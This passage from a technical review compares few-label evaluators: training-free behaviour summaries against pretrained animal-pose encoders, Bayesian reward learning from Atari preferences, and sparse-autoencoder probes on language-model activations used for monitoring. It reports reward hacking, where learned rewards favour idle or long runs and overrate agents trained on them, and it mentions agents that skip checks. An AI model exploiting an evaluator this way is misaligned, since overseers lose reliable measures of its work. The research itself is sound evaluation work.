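The next step adds to the summary each animal's distances to its two nearest neighbours, the position and velocity of the nearest one in the animal's own frame of reference, and the speed at which the gap to that neighbour is closing. For a pair of mice, this makes 70 numbers per frame.

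The summary then describes each number over time. It keeps the value at the frame and adds the mean, standard deviation and an eight-bin histogram over windows of 0.5, 2, 8 and 30 seconds centred on that frame. Where a benchmark divides its recordings into clips, another window covers the whole clip. The mouse pairs have no such window, so each of their 70 numbers becomes 41, for a total of 2,870. Principal component analysis then reduces these to the number of coordinates the benchmark allows, which is 128 for mice.

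Building the summary doesn't involve training a network. The averages, histogram edges and principal components come from unlabelled recordings and take minutes to compute on an ordinary processor. Training labels are used only in cross-validation, to choose among four layouts of the summary, and the variants of each encoder are chosen the same way. The summary describes in some detail what the animals did, unlike the content-blind rule "always name the last step".

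Chen also tested a version that replaces the keypoints with a few dozen hand-written measurements. The version for mouse pairs uses 23, including the distance between the mice, their speeds and whether each mouse's head points at the other mouse. None defines a behaviour such as attack.

### Scores with all the labels

Chen froze every representation, kept each within the benchmark's limit on coordinates, and fitted the same kind of ridge head to each. For the mouse pairs, Chen trained the head on 70 labelled videos and scored it by macro F1 over the three behaviours on 19 other videos. The triplets score is the average F1 for strain and lighting. Each of the other columns has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a column.

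| | Mouse pairs (CalMS21) | Mouse triplets (MABe22) | Flies (MABe22) | Simulated player (Shot7M2) | People (hBABEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained summary | 79.7 | 83.1 | 52.4 | 66.0 | 20.9 |
| Summary of hand-written measurements | 80.1 | 83.7 | 51.6 | 68.8 | 22.1 |
| hBehaveMAE | 75.9 | 80.3 | not run | 64.7 | 16.5 |
| BAMS | 56.6 | not run | 48.2 | 57.3 | 14.5 |
| HiDRA | 83.2 | 75.8 | cannot run | cannot run | cannot run |

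The summary beats hBehaveMAE on all four benchmarks where Chen ran both. On the mouse pairs it leads by 3.8 points (95 percent interval 2.0 to 7.4), and by more against two further training runs of the encoder. The lead comes from attack and investigation, while the two are level on mounting.

With all the labels, HiDRA is the only encoder that beats the summary, and only on mouse pairs. It forecasts where the keypoints of two mice will go, passing information between the mice. The released version combines five networks with 140 million parameters in total. Its developers pretrained it on 9,008 videos, including both mouse datasets and possibly their test videos. Even so, HiDRA trails the summary by 7.3 points on the triplets, where the labels describe whole clips. It was built for pairs, so Chen ran it on each pair of the three mice and averaged the results.

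Two design choices account for most of the summary's performance. One is using coordinates that follow each animal's body. Without the values describing neighbouring animals, the keypoints and velocities of both mice score 79.4 on the mouse pairs in these coordinates and 58.7 in camera coordinates. The same change raises the score of CEBRA-Time, a general-purpose contrastive encoder, from 49.5 to 69.7, but that of hBehaveMAE by only about a point.

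The other choice is the set of time windows. With only the values at each frame, the summary scores 45.9 on the mouse pairs, far below hBehaveMAE. Adding the windows of 0.5 and 2 seconds raises this to 82.0, slightly above its score with the full set. Attacks, investigations and mounts typically last between one and two seconds, so windows of that length cover the whole event. On the triplets, the short windows give only 71.1, while the windows of 8 seconds and longer give 82.9. Averaging over a whole run, as mean pooling does, is in effect using the longest window. This suits a label such as strain but may blur a brief event.

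### Scores with few labels

The comparison changes considerably when labels are scarce. Chen refitted the heads on 2, 4, 8, 16 and 35 of the 70 labelled mouse-pair videos, using ten different sets of videos at each size. The table below gives the summary's score minus each encoder's, so a negative number means the encoder scored higher. LISBET is a small encoder that learns from artificial tasks about social interaction, and CEBRA-Time uses body-frame keypoints.

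| Summary minus | 2 videos | 4 videos | 8 videos | 70 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hBehaveMAE | −1.3 | +3.1 | +5.2 | +3.8 |
| BAMS | −0.9 | +14.9 | +23.3 | +23.2 |
| CEBRA-Time | −18.6 | −2.7 | +7.6 | +10.1 |
| LISBET | −26.0 | −9.7 | +1.6 | +4.9 |
| HiDRA | −31.4 | −18.8 | −5.3 | −3.5 |

With two labelled videos, three encoders beat the summary by 19 to 31 points, and hBehaveMAE and BAMS tie with it. The paper's title describes the results with all the labels. A builder with very few labels who used those results to choose between LISBET and the summary would pick the wrong one.

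Part of the reason is that LISBET's embedding has 32 coordinates and the summary has 128. When Chen cut the hand-written version of the summary to 32 coordinates, its score with two videos rose from 31.6 to 50.9, against 61.1 for LISBET. With all the labels, the cut lowered its score by less than two points. Dubois and colleagues found the same trade-off in photographs. But HiDRA also has 128 coordinates and scores about 66 with two videos, so the number of coordinates can't explain its lead over the summary.

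Two videos also supply thousands of labels, because the annotators labelled every frame, though neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The triplets are closer to an evaluator with one label per run, since the strain and the lighting are the same throughout a clip. With about 76 clips, the smallest set, hBehaveMAE leads the summary by 3.8 points. With about 150 clips it still leads by 1.3, and from about 300 the summary is ahead. On Shot7M2, hBehaveMAE leads by 6.4 points at the smallest size, about 58 episodes. On hBABEL the two are practically level at the smallest size, and the summary pulls ahead as labels are added. None of these tests uses as few as a dozen labelled runs. They also slightly overstate every method's performance, because the variant used for each method was chosen using all the labels.

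Two further CalMS21 tasks resemble what a builder does when a new expert or a new question comes along. In one, the head learns from six videos labelled by a different annotator, and the summary beats hBehaveMAE by 3.4 points. In the other, the head learns each of seven new behaviours from a few videos. Chen counts the summary's score of 24.4 as a tie with both hBehaveMAE (26.9) and BAMS (23.1), while HiDRA scores 40.8. Pretraining on many varied recordings may have prepared HiDRA for questions that nobody had in mind at the time. HiDRA also differs from the other encoders in size and architecture, so the recordings may not explain its higher score.

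### What a larger head recovers

The ridge head takes one frame's vector at a time. The summary's vector already contains statistics over several seconds, but an encoder's vectors may still need some combining over time in the head. Chen therefore tried two larger heads on every representation. One is a neural network with a single hidden layer, which still takes one frame at a time. The other, the temporal head, is a convolutional network whose input also covers about a second on either side of the frame.

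| Mouse pairs, all labels | Ridge | Neural network, one frame | Temporal head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained summary | 79.7 | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| hBehaveMAE | 75.9 | 82.4 | 79.2 |
| LISBET | 74.9 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| BAMS | 56.6 | 72.7 | 83.4 |
| HiDRA | 83.2 | 88.0 | 88.4 |

BAMS is 23.2 points behind the summary with the ridge head but level with it with the temporal head, so most of the information that seemed lost was in the embeddings. The neural network recovers 16 points from single frames, using information that needed a curved boundary. The temporal head adds about 11 more, probably from information spread over successive frames. In the decomposition of error described earlier, much of BAMS's loss is the gap between the best linear head and the best head of any shape.

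A few-shot evaluator cannot easily use this. Chen trained the temporal head on all 70 labelled videos, and with only two videos it might have done no better than the ridge head. Computing statistics over time from the frozen embeddings needs no labels, so a builder could instead do that before fitting the head. Chen tried this with hBehaveMAE, using the same windows as the summary. It raised the score from 80.3 to 83.1 on the triplets, level with the summary, but lowered it from 75.9 to 73.8 on the mouse pairs. With 512 coordinates instead of 128, the windowed version reached 77.2, still below the summary.

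Averaging an embedding may fail because the order of operations matters. Suppose a mouse runs one body length to the right and back again every second. Over two seconds, its average position is in the middle and its average velocity is zero, just as if it had sat still. Its average speed is two body lengths per second, but finding that requires computing the speed at each moment before averaging. The standard deviation of the position would also reveal the movement, but not how fast the mouse ran. If an encoder represents position well but speed poorly, averaging its embedding therefore cannot recover the lost speed information.

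On Shot7M2, the summary leads hBehaveMAE by 1.4 points with the ridge head but trails it with the larger heads, by 3.7 points with the neural network and 2.6 with the temporal head. Shot7M2's labels include very brief movements, and on those hBehaveMAE was already ahead with the ridge head, by 62.9 to 52.2. On hBABEL, the summary leads with every head. The representation that scores higher with a linear head therefore may not be the one that contains more information.

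### Where body parts are and how they move

To find out what the embeddings contain, Chen fitted ridge regressions that predict each hand-written measurement from each frozen representation, without using behaviour labels. The score is R² on held-out recordings, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. "Motion" covers measurements such as speed, approach and turning.

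| | Positions: hBehaveMAE | Positions: summary | Motion: hBehaveMAE | Motion: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse pairs | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Mouse triplets | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| People | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Simulated player | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

On the three sets of real recordings, hBehaveMAE's embeddings preserve where the body parts are much better than how they move. This is expected of reconstruction with squared error, since a mouse's position in the arena varies far more than the small shifts between frames. Position in the image accounts for 78 percent of the variance in hBehaveMAE's lowest level. Averages over 30 seconds are also preserved poorly. On the mouse pairs, a linear head recovers them with an R² of 0.43 from hBehaveMAE and 0.75 from the summary. The simulated player is the exception, and hBehaveMAE also does best against the summary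 there.

A neural network raises the R² for motion only slightly, by at most 0.10 for any encoder and from 0.23 to 0.25 for the hBehaveMAE level used on the mouse pairs. Chen concludes that the motion is missing from the embeddings rather than hidden in them. That is a fair reading for single frames, although a larger network might find more, but it doesn't hold for sequences of frames. BAMS has an R² for motion of only 0.24 with the neural network, yet its embeddings score 83.4 with the temporal head. The temporal head may be doing something like calculating a body part's speed from its position in several frames.

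Across ten representations of the mouse pairs, those with more recoverable motion tend to have higher behaviour scores (rank correlation 0.82, p = 0.006). For positions, the correlation is 0.38. The ten representations come from seven encoders, three of them counted twice with different inputs, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. Motion is most recoverable from HiDRA, with an R² of 0.40, and HiDRA also has the highest behaviour score. Chen attributes this to forecasting, since predicting where a keypoint will go requires knowing how it is moving. But BAMS also learns by forecasting, and its R² for motion with a linear head is 0.15. The 30-second averages are less recoverable from HiDRA than from hBehaveMAE, which may be why HiDRA does poorly on the triplets.

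A more direct experiment gives the motion account only partial support. Chen added the missing measurements to hBehaveMAE's embedding frame by frame and refitted the ridge head on the mouse pairs. Adding motion raised the score by 0.8 points, and adding the other measurements, mostly distances and directions between the mice, raised it by 3.1. If the encoder's main defect were missing motion at each frame, adding motion should have raised the score more. Chen attributes the small gain to motion being noisy from one frame to the next and useful only when summarised over seconds, which fits the success of the time windows. The larger gain from the other measurements also means that relations between the two mice are a substantial part of what a linear head cannot read from hBehaveMAE's embedding.

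The abundance of position information does not seem to do harm by itself. Removing each mouse's position and heading from the embeddings never improved the score and usually lowered it. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance also left the rankings unchanged. Rescaling was decisive in the earlier example with topic and check, but that example used ten labels. Chen ran both tests with all the labels, when a ridge head can put large weights on small coordinates, so the results are weak evidence about the few-shot case.

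### Limits of the comparison

The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used an AI assistant to write and run the experiment code and to draft the text, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments yet. Chen retrained BAMS and hBehaveMAE on the mouse pairs, and training them poorly would make any baseline look better by comparison. Another group's results give some evidence that this did not happen. With a neural-network head, Chen's BAMS scores 72.7, compared with the 75.0 that group reported, while Chen's hBehaveMAE scores higher than theirs. The mouse-pair test set is small, however, with attacks in only 5 of its 19 videos.

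The summary's windows include frames both before and after the one being classified, which is fine for judging a finished recording but not for monitoring a live one. With windows that cover only the past, the summary falls to 75.8 on the mouse pairs and ties with hBehaveMAE. This version is behind hBehaveMAE with up to eight labelled videos.

All of these encoders work from keypoints, which record an animal's pose but not its appearance. Wang describes BEAST in *Animal Behavioral Analysis and Neural Encoding with Transformer-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*. BEAST pretrains on the video itself by combining masked reconstruction with contrastive learning, and Wang reports better action recognition in several species. Chen's results don't rule out a larger advantage for encoders given more information about the animal than its pose.

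The most important limit for anyone building an evaluator is that a training-free summary still depends on human knowledge. A person decided that behaviour looks the same whichever way the animal faces, that neighbours matter and that the useful time scales run from half a second to half a minute. Those decisions are easy to make for bodies moving in space, and they carry over from mice to people with few changes. An independent set of hand-built mouse features scores 78.7 through the same pipeline, so the decisions are not arbitrary details of one recipe.

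An agent's log has no obvious counterpart to the body's own frame. Someone who already suspects that the airline agent skips its checks can count the lookups after the last cancellation, and that count would probably reveal the skipping better than most encoders. An encoder is more useful for distinctions that nobody has thought to measure. HiDRA scored 40.8 on new behaviours, against 27.9 for the hand-written measurements, which is the best evidence here that pretraining can help with such distinctions.

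## Learning a reward for game-playing agents from 66 preference labels

The annotators of the mouse videos labelled every frame, but someone judging an agent may find it easier to say which of two whole runs went better. A linear head can learn from such comparisons too. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) presents Bayesian REX, an early evaluator of this kind for agents that play Atari games. Its head is a reward function that scores each moment of play, and the sum of the scores over a run estimates how well the agent played.

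Like a few-shot evaluator, Bayesian REX uses a frozen encoder, a linear head and a small number of labels, but it has no large stock of unlabelled logs. For each game, the encoder learned from the same 12 runs that supplied the labels, and partly from the labels themselves. The runs came from an agent at different stages of its training and were ranked by the game's score, not by a person. Twelve runs form 66 pairs, so the 66 labels amount to a single ranking. Brown and colleagues masked the on-screen score and number of lives so that the encoder could not read them.

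### From comparisons to a reward

The encoder turns each moment s, a stack of four small greyscale frames, into an embedding φ(s) of 64 numbers. The reward at that moment is w·φ(s), where w is a list of 64 weights. Adding up the moments of a run gives a total of w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of the run's embeddings. Given the weights, the probability of the labels is

P(labels | w) = product over pairs of e^(w·Φ⁺) / (e^(w·Φ⁺) + e^(w·Φ⁻)),

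where Φ⁺ belongs to the preferred run of each pair and Φ⁻ to the other. This is logistic regression on the differences Φ⁺ − Φ⁻.

Suppose the embedding had only two coordinates, with Φ⁺ = (3, 1) and Φ⁻ = (1, 2). The weights (0.6, 0.8) give totals of 2.6 and 2.2, so the label has a probability of 0.60. The weights (0.8, −0.6) give totals of 1.8 and −0.4, so the label has a probability of 0.90. This one label multiplies the plausibility of the second set of weights relative to the first by 1.5.

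Bayesian REX draws a large sample of weights in proportion to their plausibility, whereas ordinary logistic regression would keep only the best weights. The distribution it samples from is called the posterior. Each sampled set of weights gives a run a total, and the spread of these totals measures the uncertainty about that run.

### What each training objective favours

Four of the five pretraining objectives use no labels, and each favours different information.

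- Inverse dynamics predicts the player's action from the embeddings of two successive moments. An encoder can do this by following only what the player controls, so it has little reason to keep enemies that move on their own.
- Forward dynamics predicts the next embedding from the current one and the action, five steps in a row. This favours short-term changes in the surroundings. On its own, it could also be satisfied by giving every moment the same embedding.
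- Temporal distance predicts how many steps separate two moments of the same run. It favours whatever changes steadily, such as the number of bricks left in the game Breakout, over things that move back and forth, such as the paddle.
- Autoencoding rebuilds the frames from the 64 numbers. As with other kinds of reconstruction, small details such as the ball may be lost.

The fifth objective, which uses the preferences, is to predict which of two excerpts from different runs came from the better run. For every objective except autoencoding, Brown and colleagues put only one linear layer between the embedding and the prediction, to encourage an embedding that a linear head can use.

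Plots of the embeddings fit some of these expectations. In Breakout, many coordinates reversed as the game went on and so tracked elapsed time. In the racing game Enduro, some coordinates rose when the agent passed other cars, which is how a player scores. The preferences might have caused this, since they also shaped the embedding.

### Why sampling takes minutes

Earlier Bayesian methods inferred a reward from demonstrations by estimating how likely an expert pursuing each candidate reward would be to act as the demonstrator did. This required training a new agent for every candidate, which takes more than ten hours for an Atari game. The preference formula needs only the total reward of each existing run, so no new agents have to be trained.

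The linear head then removes most of the remaining computation. If each run had 1,000 moments, scoring 12 runs with a fully adjustable network would take 12,000 passes for each candidate, or 1.2 billion passes for 100,000 candidates. With a frozen encoder, 12,000 passes are enough for all 100,000. The program stores the 12 sums Φ, and each new candidate then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, plus comparing the totals. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 candidates in about five minutes on a laptop.

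The same shortcut works for judging a new agent. They averaged Φ over 100 of its games, multiplied that average by each sampled w, and used the fifth percentile of the products as a cautious estimate of how well the agent plays.

### Uncertainty about missing features

The posterior can only represent uncertainty about features that the embedding contains. Suppose two runs differ in something an expert cares about, but the encoder has dropped it and their sums Φ are equal. All 100,000 candidate sets of weights w then give the two runs the same total, which looks like certainty that the runs are equally good. Labelling one run as better leaves the posterior unchanged, because that label has probability one half under every w. Summing also loses the order of moments, just as averaging does.

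Unlike missing features, features that are in the embedding but untested by the labels show up as uncertainty in the reward. The differences between the 12 sums span at most 11 directions, so the ranking leaves at least 53 of the embedding's 64 directions unconstrained. The sampled weights vary widely along those directions, so a run that differs from the labelled ones there gets a wide range of totals. A wide range is therefore a useful warning, but a narrow one is reassuring only if the encoder kept the relevant features. Brown and colleagues list good pretraining among the assumptions behind their estimates and leave detecting missing features to future work.

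### Pretraining with and without the preferences

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), which describes an earlier version of the method, suggested pretraining the network on the preferences and mentioned the unlabelled objectives only as another option. The 2020 paper combined the two because an embedding trained on so few preferences might overfit them and miss features that matter for the true score.

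Brown and colleagues also tried each source separately. For each one, they fitted the head to the 66 preferences and then trained two new agents, one on the average of the sampled rewards and one on the most probable reward. The table gives the true game score of the better agent.

| Game | Best of the 12 runs | Preferences only | Unlabelled objectives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
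| Breakout | 32 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

The column for unlabelled objectives only is the closest to a few-shot evaluator, and its agents scored below the best labelled run in three of the five games. With preferences alone, agents beat that run in all five. Adding the unlabelled objectives to the preferences helped in three games and hurt in two, which is only weak evidence that overfitting was a serious problem. Each score is an average over 30 plays of a game, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if training were repeated. On Enduro, with both preferences and unlabelled objectives, one agent scored 488 and the other 135.

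The unlabelled embedding may have failed even though it kept the relevant features, because they were too faint to find from one ranking of 12 runs. Training an agent on a reward is also a harsher test than ranking existing runs, because the agent learns to exploit any error that raises its reward. And the encoder was pretrained on only 12 runs, so one pretrained on thousands of unlabelled runs might have done better.

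### Rewards that track the length of a run

Better Atari players usually survive longer, so a ranking by score is also roughly a ranking by length. Brown and colleagues tested whether the learned reward favoured long games by using it to evaluate an agent that does nothing. In Beam Rider, this agent survives for about 100,000 steps and scores no points. Its average total reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary agents. Its reward per step was about a nineteenth as large, but its run was 34 times as long. In this case, the more cautious fifth-percentile estimate ranked the two agents correctly, at −1,557 for the idle agent and 31.5 for the best ordinary one.

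In Seaquest, the learned reward scored the idle agent far above the best ordinary agent, with an average of 2,472 against 56 and a fifth percentile of 843 against 25. Dividing the averages by run length gives about 0.025 per step for both agents, and between 0.023 and 0.025 for the other three, so the total reward depended almost entirely on run length. Adding one idle run to the labels, ranked below the others, lowered the idle agent's average to −322.

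One of the researchers also played Space Invaders in several deliberately odd ways, such as hiding behind a barrier without shooting. Seven of these runs lasted at least 600 steps, and they form 18 pairs with different scores. The learned reward ordered 10 of the 18 pairs correctly, while always preferring the longer run gets 9 right. When Brown and colleagues scored only the first 600 steps of each run, the reward ordered 17 pairs correctly. The embedding contained useful information about play, but differences in run length had obscured it.

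The learned reward correctly ranked four human runs of equal length in Beam Rider, including one in which the player kept moving and firing while trying not to hit anything. But over 2,000 steps each, it gave 68.1 to an agent trained on the learned reward and 36.7 to an agent trained on the true score, although the first had scored 649 points and the second 2,135. An evaluator may overrate an agent trained on its rewards, which is a form of reward hacking.

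The cautious estimate could also be too low for good play. In Breakout, an agent that scored 401 points had a fifth percentile of −370, probably because none of the 12 labelled runs scored above 32. After Brown and colleagues added one run from this agent and one from an idle agent to the ranking, its fifth percentile rose to 289.

### Probes for reward and expert action

A game score depends on both the quality of the embedding and the success of the training that follows, but linear probes can test the embedding without that training. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) pretrained encoders for nine Atari games on 1.5 million frames of play by a partly trained agent. They then froze each encoder and fitted two linear heads, one to predict whether the player earned a reward at a given moment and the other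 to predict which action a fully trained agent would take. Each head had 80,000 labelled frames, so the results measure what a linear head can extract from the embedding with many labels, not with only a few.

The best encoder reached an F1 of 70.3 out of 100 for reward. Because rewards are rare, flagging every frame would score only about 8. The highest F1 for expert action was 27.7. Several actions often serve equally well in a game, which may make the expert's choice hard to predict from any embedding.

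Adding inverse dynamics improved the scores substantially. An encoder trained with BYOL only to forecast its own embeddings scored 25.9 for reward and 5.9 for action, because many of its embeddings had become nearly alike. Inverse dynamics raised those scores to 57.3 and 22.6. With Barlow Twins, which also discourages different coordinates from carrying the same information, it raised the reward score from 56.2 to 67.5.

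Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, applied the same probes to 26 games. The last column of the table gives an agent's score after brief training on the frozen embedding, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level.

| Pretraining objective | Reward F1 | Expert action F1 | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the frame (VAE) | 56.8 | 22.1 | 0.27 |
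| Match altered copies of a frame (CURL) | 52.5 | 15.5 | 0.25 |
| Match frames across time (ATC) | 65.6 | 25.8 | 0.35 |
| Forecast embeddings, with decorrelation (SimTPR) | 67.7 | 25.9 | 0.45 |
| Predict the player's action (IDM) | 64.7 | 26.5 | 0.34 |
| SimTPR with recorded actions | 71.2 | 26.9 | 0.50 |

CURL and ATC are both contrastive methods, but ATC pairs frames from different times, and its reward score is 13 points higher. The spectral account would predict this gap if rewards depend on features that persist from one moment to the next, though the methods also differ in other ways.

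Lee and colleagues also counted how many of 512 possible independent directions the embeddings used. Forecasting without protection against collapse used 156 and gave a play score of 0.19, while SimTPR used 421. But adding batch normalisation to SimTPR raised the count to 500 and lowered the play score to 0.26.

The reward probe's F1 score is a good predictor of how well agents will play. Across the nine encoders for which Zhang and colleagues list both figures, the rank correlation between reward F1 and game performance is 0.93. They report weaker correlations for the action probe, between 0.39 and 0.57. But earning points is usually visible on the screen, and neither study tested the kind of judgment an expert would make about a whole run.

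### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent encoders embed whole runs. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one without reward labels on runs from simulated walking and hopping robots in *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression*. A second network predicted each action from the robot's current state and the run's embedding, so the embedding had to capture how that robot tended to act. A small neural network then identified, with 100 percent accuracy, which of three skill levels a run came from. The task was easy because each level had 300 runs and the levels differed widely in skill.

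A competing embedding scored 33 to 34 percent at classifying runs by level, which is chance, yet it predicted a run's total reward with an error of 0.7 to 3.8 percent. Ge and colleagues defined the levels by total reward, so an embedding that predicts total reward this closely should also separate the levels. If they used the same runs for both tests, the failure probably came from fitting the classifier, not from the embedding.

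*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) reports a result much like the Atari ablation, this time in learning individual users' preferences about a robot's visuals, sounds and movements. For visuals and sounds, learning a reward directly from the raw input worked better than using purely self-supervised features, and features that also drew on people's exploratory choices worked better still. For movement, direct learning overfitted the small sets of preferences and reached an accuracy of 0.569, compared with 0.971 for the features that drew on exploratory choices.

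Whether the encoder is frozen seems to matter less than how it was trained. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), the main method worked best with a frozen representation and a linear reward. For the baselines, freezing made little difference at 5 to 10 preference queries, but updating the encoder worked better with more queries.

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to get more information from each comparison. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* points out that preferences determine the order of clips but not the reward at each step, so it also collects people's reasons for each choice. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* learns weights over a small set of named features and shows the labeller imagined runs that differ in at most two features. This prevents the other features from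 matching the labels by chance, but it is hard to do with a learned embedding because its coordinates have no names.

*Event2Reward* (2026) still uses elapsed time as a training signal that needs no human labels. It first trains a robot reward model to predict how far through a successful run each moment falls. For clips of particular events, it replaces these time labels with comparisons of progress, which may avoid rewarding a robot merely for letting time pass.

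## Classifiers on features learned without labels from a language model's activations

Brown and colleagues had to train an encoder for each Atari game, but an agent built on a language model already has one, because the model's activations can serve as embeddings. A linear probe can use them directly. Some researchers add a second round of training without labels, in which a network called a sparse autoencoder learns to re-encode each activation as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can often tell what an active feature represents. If one of those features matched what an expert was asking about, a head might identify it from very few labels.

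Studies of these classifiers use a frozen encoder and a linear head, as a few-shot evaluator does, and some also use few labels. But they classify short texts instead of whole runs, and their autoencoders were trained on general text or chats, not agent logs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each word, the language model produces an activation x, a list of a few thousand numbers. The autoencoder's first half turns x into a much longer list of features f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative and nearly all zero. Its second half produces x̂, an approximation of x, by adding up fixed directions, one per feature, in proportion to the features' values. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual loss as

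L = mean[‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ].

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Some autoencoders enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest features at each word, while JumpReLU sets every feature below a threshold to zero.

Suppose a skipped check adds a vector of length a to the activation, in a direction that no other feature covers, at a fraction p of all words. This adds p·a² to the average error if the autoencoder has no feature for the skipped check. Adding one, whose best value is a − λ/2 (if that is positive), lowers the loss by p(a − λ/2)². If a is 2, λ is 1 and the skipped check affects one word in 10,000, the loss falls by 0.000225. If the autoencoder could instead split a broad feature, active at one word in ten, into two more specific ones, and this lowered the loss by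 just 0.01 at each of those words, the average loss would fall by 0.001, more than four times as much. An autoencoder with room for only one more feature will therefore tend to split the common one.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that many of the features added in larger autoencoders are narrower versions of existing ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) finds no feature for purple underparts in bird photographs, and attributes this to the small number of birds that have them. A distinction without its own feature may still be spread across several others, or it may end up in the reconstruction error, where a classifier trained on the features cannot use it.

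### Why sparse features might save labels

Because most features are rarely active, few match the labels by chance. Suppose there are 16,000 features, each active in 1 percent of texts independently of the others, and an expert labels five texts of each class. The chance is less than two in a million that even one of them is active in all five positive texts and none of the negative ones by accident, so a feature with this pattern is almost certainly relevant.

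The advantage disappears if the distinction is spread over several features that are each active in only some of the positive texts. By chance, about 730 of the 16,000 features would be active in exactly one positive text and no negative ones, and the head could not separate these from the useful ones.

Extra negative examples reduce the expected number of such chance matches, from 730 with five negative texts to 0.03 with 1,000. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested heads on both raw activations and sparse features with one to ten positive examples. Using many negatives, rather than only as many as there were positives, raised the average AUROC of the five best heads by 0.045 on spam (with 1,750 negatives) and by 0.055 on dishonest answers (with 340). The gain almost vanished with 50 to 150 positives. Builders often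 have plenty of sound runs to use as negatives, so this is an easy improvement with either representation.

### Scarce, imbalanced and noisy labels

Comparing a head trained on sparse features with one trained on raw activations isolates the effect of the re-encoding, because both use the same frozen language model. Neither the re-encoding nor whitening adds information, but only the re-encoding can lose some.

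Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They read the activation of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, at the last word of each text. Their sparse heads used the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes in the training examples. They compared these with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on the raw activations.

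Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse heads to the available methods would help a builder who always picks the method with the best validation score. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, this builder would pick a sparse head on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. They then varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5 to 95 percent, and found no meaningful average gain from sparse heads at any setting. Results on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, were similar.

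To test noisy labels, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels at random. This made some validation labels wrong too, so they compared one sparse head directly with logistic regression on raw activations. The sparse head did worse on average. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes scarce, imbalanced and noisy labels as exceptions in which the researchers' sparse heads win, but they win only on some individual tasks, not on average.

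With very few labels, most methods had perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the sparse heads. A builder with a dozen labelled runs would often face the same ties and have little basis for choosing a representation.

One task gave a more encouraging result for sparse features. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with the labels on about 25 percent of the sentences in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On those sentences, a single feature that responds to ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any classifier that follows the original labels less closely will do better where those labels are wrong. Across all the sentences, the feature and logistic regression were about equally accurate.

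The sparse heads also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature does not respond to the French phrase. An evaluator could fail in the same way if its feature for a lookup responded only to one airline's name for that tool.

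### Combining the words of a text

Most of those tests used only the last word, but evidence in an agent's log can appear anywhere. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also took the maximum of each feature over all the words of a text, on a random sample of their tasks. Sparse heads with access to these maxima beat heads that used the last word's raw activations on 19.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.2 percent for sparse heads that used only the last word. When the competing heads could also learn which words to weight, the sparse heads won on only 8.7 percent of tasks, so most of their apparent advantage came from using the whole text.

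*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Classifiers that used the maximum value of each sparse feature beat classifiers that used raw activations. Tillman and Mossing, working at OpenAI, used a version of GPT-4o and an autoencoder with about 512,000 features. One of their datasets contained 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for content such as harassment and violence. Their raw-activation classifiers used either the last word or the maximum of each coordinate, so they lacked the learned weighting that removed much of the sparse features' advantage in the other study.

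Sparsity itself may not have caused the gain. Tillman and Mossing got equivalent results using the maxima of the features' values from before TopK set most of those values to zero. The autoencoder may have helped mainly by supplying directions along which taking a maximum is useful.

When extra computation is acceptable, Tillman and Mossing instead recommend adding the question to the language model's input, for example by asking whether the passage contains violence, and fitting the head to the resulting activations. Heads fitted this way needed fewer labels than the other kinds, probably because the question makes the relevant distinction more prominent in the activations. A builder could likewise ask whether the agent confirmed its cancellations, though the model would then have to process every log again.

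### Harmful intent

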